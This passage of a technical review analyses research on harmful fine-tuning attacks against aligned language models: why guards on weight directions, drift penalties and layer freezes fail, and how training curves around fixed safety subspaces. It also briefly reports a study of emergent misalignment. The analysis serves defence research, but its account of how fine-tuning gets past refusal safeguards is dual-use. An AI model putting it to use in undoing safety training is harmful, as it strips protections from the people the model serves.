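
If only a few directions led to harmful behaviour, a random slice of parameter space would almost certainly miss them. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, such a slice contains on average 1/4,096 of the squared length of any direction fixed in advance. Any direction a defence had chosen beforehand would therefore have contributed almost nothing to these runs, yet the model still became harmful. This is good evidence against any defence that guards a short, fixed list of directions.

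Even a rank-one slice has many trainable numbers. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, B has 4,096 of them. Lu and colleagues normally apply LoRA to all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which would give about 1.4 million trainable numbers in each run. That is less than 0.02% of the model but far more than a single line through parameter space. The result doesn't contradict the safety basin, because Peng and colleagues moved the weights to random points, whereas these runs used the gradient to search 1.4 million dimensions for a harmful point.

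The near-zero similarities add less to the argument than they seem to. Take two updates to a matrix with two rows and two columns, both with B = (3, 4). If A is (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other, the updates are

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 3, 0 | 4, 0 |
| A = (0, 1) | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |

These updates are orthogonal, yet both push the output in the direction (3, 4). Two random choices of A are almost always close to orthogonal, which makes the updates close to orthogonal whatever B training produces, as Lu and colleagues also prove. The similarities therefore don't show whether training found eight different ways of undoing refusal or the same way eight times.

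If the eight runs pushed the layers' outputs in much the same direction, constraining those outputs could block all eight, even though constraining a short list of weight directions could not. Lu and colleagues' own defence, which holds the final hidden state in place, relies on a similar possibility.

Eight runs are enough to rule out that harmful slices are rare, but not to show that every slice is harmful. If three in ten slices were safe, all eight attacks would still succeed about 6% of the time. That uncertainty hardly helps a defender, who needs nearly all of the unguarded space to be safe. We also can't tell from the final scores whether the restriction slowed the attack, and a delay could matter to a provider that limits the length of training.

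No defence was active during the eight runs, so they provide little evidence about defences that adapt as the model changes. SafeGrad, for example, would recompute its correction at every step inside a random slice too. The test is much stronger evidence against methods that choose their guarded subspace once, from a limited set of examples, and leave everything else unconstrained.

### Holding the hidden states in place

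The remaining experiment constrained representations. Lu and colleagues again trained the model on harmful examples for 600 steps, this time penalizing differences between its hidden states and the aligned model's in every layer. They measured drift as the distance between the two sets of hidden states, averaged over the layers. For comparison, they also trained on harmless data without the penalty.

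Drift stayed near 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. (The graph's caption gives the later step as 600.) The harmless run drifted further than the harmful one. A provider that capped total drift, or treated it as a warning sign, would therefore stop this harmless customer before it stopped the attacker.

The result shows that the amount of drift is a poor measure of safety. Hidden states may still carry a usable signal, because an average over layers discards the location of the change. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the average drift is 35 whether every layer drifts by 35 or 31 layers drift by 30 and the last by 190. The average also ignores direction, so a shift towards compliance counts the same as an equally large shift in writing style. A penalty that targeted particular layers, prompts or directions might succeed where this one failed.

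This penalty was also soft, and the experiment tested only one strength. The drift of 35 was smaller than the drift in the harmless run, but the hidden states could still change considerably. A stronger penalty might have kept the harmful score down while making the model worse at the customer's task, an effect the experiment did not measure.

The test applies most directly to LDIFS, which also penalises drift during fine-tuning. In the *Antidote* comparison, LDIFS lowered the harmful score by only about seven points when a fifth of the data was harmful. Vaccine and T-Vaccine act before release and do not limit drift afterwards, but the experiment challenges their assumption that refusal fails because hidden states move too far. A model can evidently lose refusal while its average drift stays constant, so making it resist drift of a given size may not be enough to preserve refusal.

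### Hard limits and other models

All three experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples from BeaverTails and a low learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate in the main *Antidote* experiments. A low rate keeps each step short, so a higher rate could change the distances of 0.9 and 2. Other models may have fewer harmful settings within reach.

Freezing part of the network is a stricter constraint than a soft penalty, because a frozen weight can't move at all. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reviews two earlier lines of work in which researchers identified weights linked to safety and froze them. In both cases, fine-tuning still made the model unsafe.

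Lee and colleagues tested a much larger freeze on six models from four families, with harmful examples from a different dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They found the depth at which restoring the original model's hidden state brought refusal back, then froze every layer up to that depth. On Llama-3.1-8B, they froze 18 of the 32 layers. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal was close to zero on all six models, as it was without the freeze.

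As Lee and colleagues froze more layers of Llama, the total length of the update fell to 0.55 of its unrestricted value, but the average change in each unfrozen matrix rose to 1.57 times its former size. The remaining layers compensated for the frozen ones by changing more, as the redundancy argument predicts.

The freeze still had some effect. On Llama, refusal survived fine-tuning on ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. Even at 100 examples, the freeze reduced the share of answers from all six models that a moderation model labelled unsafe. On OLMo-2-13B, that share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, partly because more of its answers contained legal or ethical warnings without an explicit refusal.

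Redundancy can also be limited. When Lee and colleagues trained only the last one or two layers, the two OLMo models still refused between 33% and 96% of harmful prompts, while the other four models refused 13% or less.

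## What the redundancy proofs establish

Lu and colleagues support their eight random runs with two short proofs. The first shows that updates from different random slices of parameter space are almost orthogonal, and the second shows that nearly every slice contains a direction in which the harmful loss falls. From these they conclude that a defence cannot stop harmful training by forbidding a limited set of directions. Both proofs are correct, but they are not enough to establish that conclusion.

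### The angle between two random updates

The proofs concern the experiment's rank-one update, with a random, frozen A and a trainable B. In symbols, it is

ΔW = BAᵀ

where A and B are both columns and Aᵀ is A written as a row. Each entry of A comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and B starts at zero.

To find the angle between two updates, multiply their matching entries and add up the products. For updates built from A₁, B₁ and A₂, B₂, this sum equals (B₁·B₂)(A₁·A₂). Dividing by the lengths gives

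cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(B₁, B₂) × cos(A₁, A₂)

No cosine exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the two updates are at least as close to orthogonal as A₁ and A₂ are, for any B that training produces (Proposition E.1).

Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so A has 4,096 entries for most of its matrices. The dot product A₁·A₂ is a sum of 4,096 random terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its typical size is √4,096 = 64. Each vector also has a length of about 64. The typical cosine between them is 64/(64 × 64) = 1/64, or about 0.016, which is an angle of about 89 degrees.

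Lu and colleagues measured cosines below 0.01 and took them as confirmation that the eight attacks were independent. They don't report how they calculated the cosines, and that determines whether the figure is evidence about B. Llama has 224 matrices to adapt, seven in each of its 32 layers. If they joined all the updates into one long vector, the chance errors would largely cancel, and the typical cosine would be about 0.001 even if all eight runs had learned the same B's, provided the updates in different matrices were similar in length. If they compared a single matrix, identical B's would almost certainly have pushed some of the 28 pairs above 0.01, so the result would suggest that the B's differed. Comparing the B's directly would settle the question, but the paper doesn't do this.

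### A downhill direction in almost every slice

Orthogonal updates matter to a defender only if they can do harm, which Proposition E.2 is meant to show. Let G be the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to B is GA. If GA isn't zero, training can set B to −ηGA, which lowers the loss by about η‖GA‖² for small enough η.

GA is zero only if A is orthogonal to every row of G. If G is non-zero, the vectors A that satisfy this form a subspace of at most 4,095 dimensions. A random A has zero probability of lying in that subspace, just as a random point in a room has zero probability of lying on a given plane. So almost every slice contains a downhill direction.

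The slope may be very gentle. On average, a random slice keeps 1/4,096 of the gradient's squared length, so for a step of a given length the loss typically falls about 1/64 as fast as it would along the full gradient. The proposition would still hold if the slope were a millionth as steep.

Lu and colleagues then add a defence that forbids k input directions. With k = 100, 3,996/4,096 (97.6%) of a random A's squared length lies outside the guarded subspace. The attacker's gradient becomes G′A, where G′ is G without its guarded part, and the same reasoning applies to G′.

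But the 97.6% figure describes A, which is random, and the defender's success depends on G, which isn't. A defender who picked 100 directions at random would leave about 97.6% of G untouched, but one who picked the directions in which G is largest could leave very little. If the guarded subspace contains every row of G, then G′ is zero and no choice of A helps the attacker.

The paper sets this case aside because defences work from finite data, which should keep k far below the width of the model. But a small k doesn't rule the case out, since G can occupy few directions in a matrix of any width. The proof requires only that G have a rank of at least one, so it covers a harmful gradient that lies along a single direction. It therefore can't support the paper's closing claim that the harmful gradient "is not aligned with any single low-dimensional subspace".

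The proof also doesn't depend on there being many harmful settings. It works for a matrix of width 2 and for any loss, including the loss on refusals. The proposition is a general fact about gradients, so the evidence for redundancy has to come from elsewhere.

The guard in the proof is also a simplified model of the defences that the argument targets. Lu and colleagues name Booster and gradient routing, but unlike the guard, neither removes directions from the gradient while the customer trains.

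### From a downhill step to harmful behaviour

A downhill first step doesn't guarantee that training will arrive anywhere harmful. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and a harmful loss of

(w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 3)²

The loss starts at 18, and the model complies with harmful requests once the loss falls below 4. If training can change only w₁, the loss falls until w₁ = 3 and stops at 9, so the model never complies.

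Lu and colleagues concede that their result is local in this sense. They rely on the eight successful runs, and on older research into how many dimensions training needs, to support what the result does not cover.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks in random subspaces. Instead of adjusting all D weights, they adjusted a short list of d numbers, z, and set the weights to

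θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a random matrix that never changes. They raised d until good solutions appeared and called that value the intrinsic dimension of the task.

Their introductory example has 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. The numbers can vary in 990 dimensions while still meeting these ten conditions, so the intrinsic dimension is the remaining 10. A random subspace almost surely contains a solution if it has ten dimensions and almost surely doesn't if it has nine. This holds because the solutions form a flat surface. A neural network's solutions probably form a curved set, which even a large enough subspace can miss, so researchers have to find the intrinsic dimension by experiment.

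For a network with 199,210 weights that recognised handwritten digits, 750 trained numbers were enough to reach 90% of full performance. Li and colleagues then tested 20 networks of different sizes. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every added weight added a redundant dimension. This result supports the claim that large models are redundant much better than either of the two propositions does.

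Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at recognising paraphrases. A similar task with about a hundred times as much training data took 774. Larger models generally needed fewer. The 90% threshold is lenient, however. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, a restricted run has to reach only 76.5%.

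*How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) explains why success can be so consistent. Larsen, Fort and colleagues found that the chance of reaching a given loss jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the random subspace passes a threshold size. A lower target loss raises this threshold, and starting closer to the target reduces it. They compare this to looking for the moon in one random direction, which is more likely to work the closer the moon is. An aligned model may start very close to harmful behaviour, as the harmful weights at a distance of 0.88 suggest, so a fairly small random subspace could be enough to reach it.

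The slices in the eight runs were large by these standards. Each Llama layer has three matrices with 4,096 outputs, two with 1,024 and two with 14,336. B needs one number per output, or 43,008 per layer and 1,376,256 across all 32 layers. That is nearly 1,800 times the 774 numbers that RoBERTa-Large needed, so it is unsurprising that all eight runs succeeded.

Writing text may take more dimensions than sorting sentences, though. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to solve school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers. Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers raised it only to 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million.

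Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training uses up capacity on irrelevant details of the example answers. Harmful fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs is also supervised, so 1.4 million numbers may give an attacker less freedom than the comparison with RoBERTa implies. All eight runs used slices of the same size, and testing several smaller sizes would show how much freedom an attacker needs.

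### Why redundancy does not defeat every guard

A low intrinsic dimension means that harmful settings are hard to miss at random. They may still be easy to fence off deliberately.

The earlier toy model has 10,000 weights and complies once their sum reaches 3. Its intrinsic dimension is one, and the other 9,999 dimensions are redundant. Training along almost any random line will bring the sum to 3, and two such lines have a typical cosine of only 1/100. Random runs on this model would therefore succeed every time and produce nearly orthogonal updates, as on Llama.

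Yet a defender could stop all of them by forbidding one direction, (1, 1, …, 1). Movement orthogonal to that direction leaves the sum at zero, so no amount of further training would make the model comply. By contrast, freezing 100 individual weights would hardly slow the training, so which directions the defender forbids matters much more than how many.

The random runs succeed in this example because they travel further, typically about 100 times the length of the direct route. Only a tiny part of their movement changes the sum, but over a long distance that is enough.

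The same could have happened on Llama. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs, an update inside a random slice typically has to be about 64 times as long as a direct update to move the matrix equally far along a direction fixed in advance. This set-up easily produces long updates, because A alone has a length of about 64 and multiplies every change in B. Lu and colleagues don't report how long the eight updates were. If they were of ordinary length, the runs remain good evidence against a short list of forbidden directions. If they were dozens of times longer, all eight runs could have reached harmful behaviour by changing the same few quantities.

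Experiments on small image classifiers suggest that some directions matter far more than others. Larsen and colleagues trained networks normally, extracted the main directions of the training path, and then trained again using only those. Between 20 and 60 directions were enough for full accuracy, while random subspaces of that size did much worse. The experiment showed that these directions were sufficient for training but not that they were necessary, and a guard has to cover the necessary ones.

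### Choosing a guard from the gradient

A defender could look for the important directions in the gradient. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) split each gradient matrix produced by refusal examples into singular directions, which are pairs of input and output directions ranked by how much of the matrix they account for. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 20 accounted for 92% of the gradient's squared length and the top 100 for 96%.

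Refusal gradients are inevitably somewhat concentrated, because refusals are short and each token adds one input–output pair to the gradient. But if harmful gradients were equally concentrated and the defender knew their main directions, guarding 100 directions would leave 4% of the gradient's squared length free instead of 97.6%.

Zhang and colleagues go further, describing the main refusal directions as nearly opposite to harmful gradients. If so, a defender could find the harmful directions using only refusal examples. But in the SafeGrad measurements, the cosine between the alignment and harmful gradients was only −0.16 even with wholly harmful data, whereas exact opposites would give −1. The two results come from different models and different ways of computing the alignment gradient, so they don't directly contradict each other.

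Even a guard that catches most of the gradient may fail. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that the gradient soon lies mostly in a few directions, about as many as the classifier has categories. *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* found that the training loss stopped falling when each update was confined to those directions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, in which removing those directions from every update barely changed the course of training. In these networks, the small remainder of the gradient reduced the loss. If harmful fine-tuning behaves similarly, the 4% of the gradient that escapes a guard could be the part that teaches the model harmful behavior.

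The number of free dimensions isn't a reliable guide to whether an attack can succeed either. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) describes a small network that learned well in about 300 dimensions of one subspace but needed about 4,000 of another. The unhelpful dimensions were those in which a small change to the starting weights stays almost the same size through training. An attacker left with thousands of such dimensions might make little progress. These were all small networks trained from scratch, so they show what can happen in training generally, but measurements on harmful fine-tuning would be stronger evidence.

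### Guarding what a matrix puts out

The defence in the paper's argument forbids directions on the input side of a matrix, where A operates. A defender could instead forbid directions on the output side. Every column of BAᵀ is a multiple of B, so if B lies in the span of the forbidden output directions, the defence removes the entire update whatever A is. *LoX* (2025) locates safety on the output side, defining a safety subspace by the main output directions of the change that alignment made to each matrix.

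Such a guard could catch all eight updates if the runs had learned similar B's. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, found this pattern in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa-Large on one paraphrase task from five random starts, letting both A and B change, and only the B matrices came out similar across runs. When they trained on different tasks, the B matrices differed too.

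Zhu and colleagues also found that LoRA works nearly as well with a random, frozen A as with a trained one, but less well when B is frozen and A is trained. Inputs tend to carry the same information in many places, so a random sample of those places is often enough, and training B can still move the output in any direction. The eight harmful runs therefore restricted A, the half of LoRA that matters less, and left the attacker free to choose every output direction.

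An output guard wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack. Similar B's would show which outputs training tends to use, but it might also succeed with others. If the guard forbids 100 of a matrix's 4,096 output dimensions, B can still use the other 3,996. Proposition E.2 extends to this case, so a downhill direction remains unless the forbidden dimensions contain every column of the harmful gradient. Forbidding the directions that the eight B's share and training again would test whether such a guard works, but Lu and colleagues report no such run.

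### The argument that survives

This leaves a narrower case against guards that a defender fixes in advance. Any guard that omits part of the harmful gradient leaves a direction in which the harmful loss falls. A provider that can't identify the harmful examples has to build its guard from other data, so the guard will almost certainly omit part of that gradient. Only experiments can show whether the omission is enough for an attacker, but the results on intrinsic dimension suggest that fine-tuning often needs only a small subspace of the weights. Lee and colleagues' freezing experiment adds direct evidence, since refusal still collapsed on Llama with 18 of its 32 layers frozen.

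The defender therefore has to find something that harmful behaviour requires, as the toy model requires a change in the sum of its weights. Showing that harmful training usually moves in the forbidden directions isn't enough, because it may succeed without them. The requirement has to hold even for harmful examples the defender has never seen. The guard must also leave customers enough freedom to learn their own tasks, which depends on whether harmful updates can be separated from useful ones.

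The number of weights in a model doesn't rule out such a guard. But in the toy model the direction to forbid is the same at every point in parameter space, which isn't guaranteed in a language model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates that start orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety do not stay orthogonal during training.

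## The curvature argument: constraints fixed at the start go out of date

A guard computed on the aligned model can go out of date as fine-tuning changes the model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Max Springer and colleagues at Princeton argue that a guard can fail for this reason even if it initially covers every direction that matters for safety. They wanted to explain why harmless fine-tuning so often weakens refusal, but they also expect gradient filters and fixed projections to give only temporary protection, because both rely on a snapshot of the model taken before fine-tuning.

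### What a random update would do

Springer and colleagues begin with a null model in which fine-tuning barely affects safety. In this model, safety depends on d directions in an n-dimensional parameter space, and fine-tuning on an unrelated task moves the weights in a random direction. On average, a share d/n of the update's squared length falls within the subspace spanned by the d safety-sensitive directions. For a model with eight billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, the share is one part in 80 million, so an update of length 1 moves the weights only about 0.0001 within that subspace. They prove that a much larger overlap is very unlikely.

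Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this, and the damage depends on the data. In their own experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the harmfulness of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 1.76 on a judge's 1-to-5 scale. Another 100 Alpaca examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples, raised it to 3.70. If updates were random, two sets of the same size from the same source should do about the same damage.

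The null model makes two assumptions that training violates. Training follows a gradient, which can point towards the sensitive subspace however small that subspace is. The sensitive directions can also change during training, because the model's response to a change in its weights depends on its current weights.

### Measuring sensitivity with the Fisher matrix

To find the sensitive directions, Springer and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's answers respond to small changes in its weights. Let s be the gradient of the log-probability of an answer. The matrix is the average of ssᵀ over a set of safety prompts and the answers that the aligned model gives to them:

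F = average of ssᵀ

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the average squared slope of the log-probability along v. The importance factors in elastic weight consolidation are the diagonal entries of such a matrix, one for each weight. The other entries are needed to find sensitive directions that combine many weights. These directions are the eigenvectors of F, which are mutually orthogonal, and the eigenvalue of each is its sensitivity.

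The safety loss is the average fall in the log-probability of the ideal answers to the safety prompts. If the aligned model already gives those answers with the right probabilities, a small change Δθ in the weights raises the safety loss by about

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

This formula assumes that no small change to the aligned model would make it safer. Real models don't meet this assumption, since extra refusal training can still reduce their unsafe answers. An appendix weakens the assumption that the model is perfectly aligned, but still requires the safety loss to be flat at the starting point.

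### Three conditions and a fourth-power law

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights θ₀, and let H be the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. P projects onto the d most sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
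- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ is close to zero, so the first training step barely enters the sensitive subspace.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ is at least γ, for some γ above zero.

The product Hg describes how the gradient changes as training moves the weights along it. Coupling means that this change has a component in the sensitive subspace even though the gradient itself has almost none. The factor F^½ gives more weight to the more sensitive directions.

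Now treat training as continuous, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights move with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes, which gives them an acceleration of Hg. Their displacement is therefore

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms in t³ and above

Projecting onto the sensitive subspace removes nearly all of the first term and leaves the second. Drift into the subspace thus grows with the square of training time, and its length, weighted by sensitivity, is at least about γt²/2. The safety loss is half the square of that length:

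safety loss ≈ γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. Springer and colleagues suggest that this is why refusal seems to fail suddenly after a period of little change.

A gradient that overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start causes damage sooner, with drift proportional to t and safety loss to t². Harmful data probably produces such a gradient, since in the SafeGrad experiments its gradient opposed the alignment gradient from the outset. Curvature isn't needed to explain why harmful fine-tuning works on an undefended model, but it would matter if a defence had already removed the initial overlap.

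A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Both start at zero, and the losses are

fine-tuning loss = −x + cxy

safety loss = ½ky²

with c = 0.1 and k = 100. Only y affects safety. The fine-tuning gradient is (−1 + cy, cx), which is (−1, 0) at the start, so the first step changes x alone. As soon as x is positive, however, the gradient has a y component of cx, and training starts to push y down. To a close approximation, x = t and y = −ct²/2. The safety loss is about 0.008 at time 0.5, 0.125 at time 1 and 2 at time 2.

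A provider that inspected only the first gradient would pass this dataset as harmless. Guo and colleagues tested a similar filter. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, then fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that matched least. The share of unsafe answers still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. With another ranking method, it was 66.7%. The first gradient is therefore somewhat informative about risk but a poor safeguard. The result is consistent with the curvature argument but doesn't confirm it, because full fine-tuning on 100 examples also damages these models more generally.

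### Experiments on two small models

Springer and colleagues first checked whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. A full Fisher matrix for a language model is too large to compute, so they treated each weight matrix separately and compressed its gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection. Using 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, they found that the eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of matrix.

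Some of this low-rank structure is automatic, because a Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues. Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison between Fisher matrices computed from 100 refusals and from 100 answers to science questions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. This difference supports the low-rank condition, though it may be partly because refusals resemble one another.

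Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. A judge scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
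| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Financial advice that is risky | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Medical advice that is bad | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The overlap score for each run, ΔwᵀFΔw, is calculated from the weight change Δw that training produced, and is twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts. Under full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice had scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while the three ordinary datasets scored much lower. However, the score for the selected Alpaca examples didn't stand out from the ordinary ones. School mathematics also had a low score, yet it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.68 for the selected Alpaca examples.

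Under LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which make a Fisher matrix computed before training less relevant. This is a serious gap because LoRA is the usual method in experiments on harmful fine-tuning. Two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA left harmfulness at 1.10, slightly below the starting value, which contradicts the paper's claim that degradation is unavoidable.

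The overlap score describes only where an update ended up, so an update that entered the sensitive subspace at the first step could have the same score as one that curved into it later. The coupling γ is the term that distinguishes the curvature argument, but Springer and colleagues did not measure it because they considered second derivatives to require too much computation. That is true of the full matrix H, but the coupling requires only the product Hg, which a program can estimate by comparing the gradients before and after one small step. They also did not plot safety loss against training time, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

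### A guard that acts at every step

The theorem describes unconstrained training. In the two-weight model, if a provider deletes the y component of the gradient at every step, y stays at zero, x keeps growing, and the safety loss stays at zero however long training lasts. The coupling is as strong as before, but the projection removes its effect at every step. Fine-tuning still works almost as well, with a loss at time 2 of −2.00 with the projection and −2.05 without it.

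Projecting the gradient does not always stop the weights from moving in a guarded direction. Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the step can have a component in that direction even when the projected gradient has none. A provider can prevent this by projecting the step instead of the gradient.

A fixed guard fails for a deeper reason if the sensitive direction rotates. Keep the same fine-tuning loss but change the safety loss to

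½k(y + 0.05x²)²

At the starting point the Fisher matrix is the same as before, with y as the only sensitive direction. But the safe settings now lie on a curve, y = −0.05x², and the sensitive direction turns as x grows. By x = 2 it has turned about 11 degrees. A guard that always blocks movement along y keeps training on the line y = 0, which moves away from the curve. The safety loss therefore rises to 0.125 at time 1 and to 2 at time 2, the same as in the original example with no guard. A guard that recomputed the sensitive direction at every step would follow the curve and keep the loss close to zero.

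Without any guard, the training path in this second example happens to follow the curve, and the safety loss at time 2 is only about 0.0002. All three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition still hold, with the same γ as before, so the condition doesn't guarantee the fourth-power law. The proof neglects an error term of order t³, which early in training can be larger than a term of order t⁴. An appendix accounts for rotation by subtracting ρt² from the drift of γt²/2, where ρ depends on how fast the sensitive subspace can turn. The main text calls this a minor correction, but the two terms grow at the same rate, so the result holds only if the drift from coupling is larger than the correction for rotation.

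Springer and colleagues write that coupling will defeat a projection "unless projections are continuously updated" to track the sensitive subspace. Updating does matter, but because the subspace rotates, since coupling alone cannot defeat a constraint applied at every step.

### How fast the sensitive directions rotate

Many defences fix their constraints before training starts. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect the inputs that a weight matrix receives while the aligned model refuses harmful prompts. They then project each update so that the matrix's output on these inputs stays almost unchanged, and they use the same projection throughout training. But if training changes other matrices, the same prompts produce different inputs to this one, which the projection may not cover, so they also penalise changes in activations.

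How much coverage a fixed guard loses depends on how fast the sensitive directions rotate. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) has the longest measurement of this. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, then law, then code, for roughly 940 steps each. Its guard covered the most sensitive directions of a Fisher matrix, about eight per layer, and was recomputed after each subject. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 at the three updates, and 0.82 from beginning to end, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. So after about 2,800 steps, at most about a third of the sensitive subspace, by squared length, had moved outside the original guard.

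Despite that rotation, a fixed subspace kept most of SafeAnchor's benefit. On a combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, the model fell from 91.4 to 43.6 under ordinary LoRA, to 85.2 under SafeAnchor, and to 80.1 when Guo, Wu and Yiu never updated SafeAnchor's subspace. However, both versions of SafeAnchor also penalised changed answers and could train briefly on safety data if refusal weakened. All the training data was harmless. Harmful data might rotate the subspace faster, because it changes the behaviour that defines the sensitive directions.

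*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang et al., 2026) found much faster change. It computed the gradient of a safety score, kept the largest components, and compared them with the same components later in training. Across four models and four harmless tasks, 16 steps was the longest span over which the cosine similarity stayed above 0.8 in every case. The two results are compatible because a gradient can change a great deal while staying within nearly the same subspace. The *ASCENT* measure reflects the size and sign of each component, whereas SafeAnchor compares only the subspaces.

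ASCENT recomputes its guard every 16 steps. On news classification, the average attack success rate was 3.9% with an update every four steps, 5.4% with one every 16 and 9.0% with one every 24. The increase may come from an outdated guard, but it may also come from having fewer updates, since each one pushes the weights directly towards safer answers. Qi, Wang and colleagues didn't separate the two effects in this comparison.

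The sensitivity can change in strength as well as direction. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue for refusals had risen 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. They see the rise as a cause of lost refusal, but it could also be a consequence. The slope of a refusal's log-probability is shallow when the model is almost certain to refuse and steeper when it is less certain, so the eigenvalue would tend to rise as refusals became less likely.

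### Through the guard or around it

The redundancy and curvature arguments both imply that a fixed constraint will fail, but for different reasons. Lu and colleagues hold that training goes around the constrained directions, using others that also lead to harmful behaviour. On the curvature view, harmful behaviour returns through the sensitive directions themselves. If the constraint applies only at the start, training curves back into the directions it covered. If it applies at every step, those directions stay blocked, but sensitivity shifts to other directions.

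A provider can solve only one of these problems by updating the guard. In the toy model with 10,000 weights, a defence that freezes 100 of them will fail however often it changes which 100 it freezes. In the curved example, however, guarding one direction is enough as long as the provider keeps updating it.

Existing experiments don't settle which explanation is right. Lu and colleagues compared the updates from their eight unguarded runs with one another, not with a sensitive subspace. Checking whether a defended run moved in its guarded directions wouldn't help either, because projecting at every step makes that movement zero under both explanations.

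A better test would train on harmful data, apply a guard at every step, and vary both the number of directions the guard covers and how often the provider recomputes them. If a guard of 100 directions fails when fixed but holds when the provider recomputes it every ten steps, rotation would be the cause. If it fails even when constantly recomputed, and only a much larger guard holds, training is using harmful directions that the smaller guard doesn't cover.

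Researchers could also measure directly whether an update follows the sensitive subspace as it rotates. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* uses an energy-kept ratio, the fraction of an update's squared length that remains after projection onto a chosen subspace, but applies it to fixed subspaces. The new test would compute this ratio for both the original sensitive subspace and a newly computed one, with a random subspace of the same size as the baseline.

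The two explanations are partly compatible. To stop refusing a prompt, a model must at some point move in a direction that, at that point, affects its answer to that prompt. If the training steps were small enough, a constantly updated guard covering all such directions would therefore preserve the answers to the prompts used to compute it. Training could get around the guard only by changing the answers to other harmful prompts. A practical guard covers far fewer directions, so small effects from the many directions it leaves out could also add up.

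*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) suggests that training can get around a constraint on the weights and still produce harm through the same few directions in the hidden states. Nadaf studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on narrow bad advice, and identified a few directions in its hidden states that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient made no difference, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. In a separate test, Nadaf edited the weights after training to clear the subspace, and about 97% of the activity that carried the misalignment re-formed inside it. The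 study covers only one model, and it concerns broad misalignment rather than loss of refusal.

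## The shallow-alignment argument: the harmful ability was never removed

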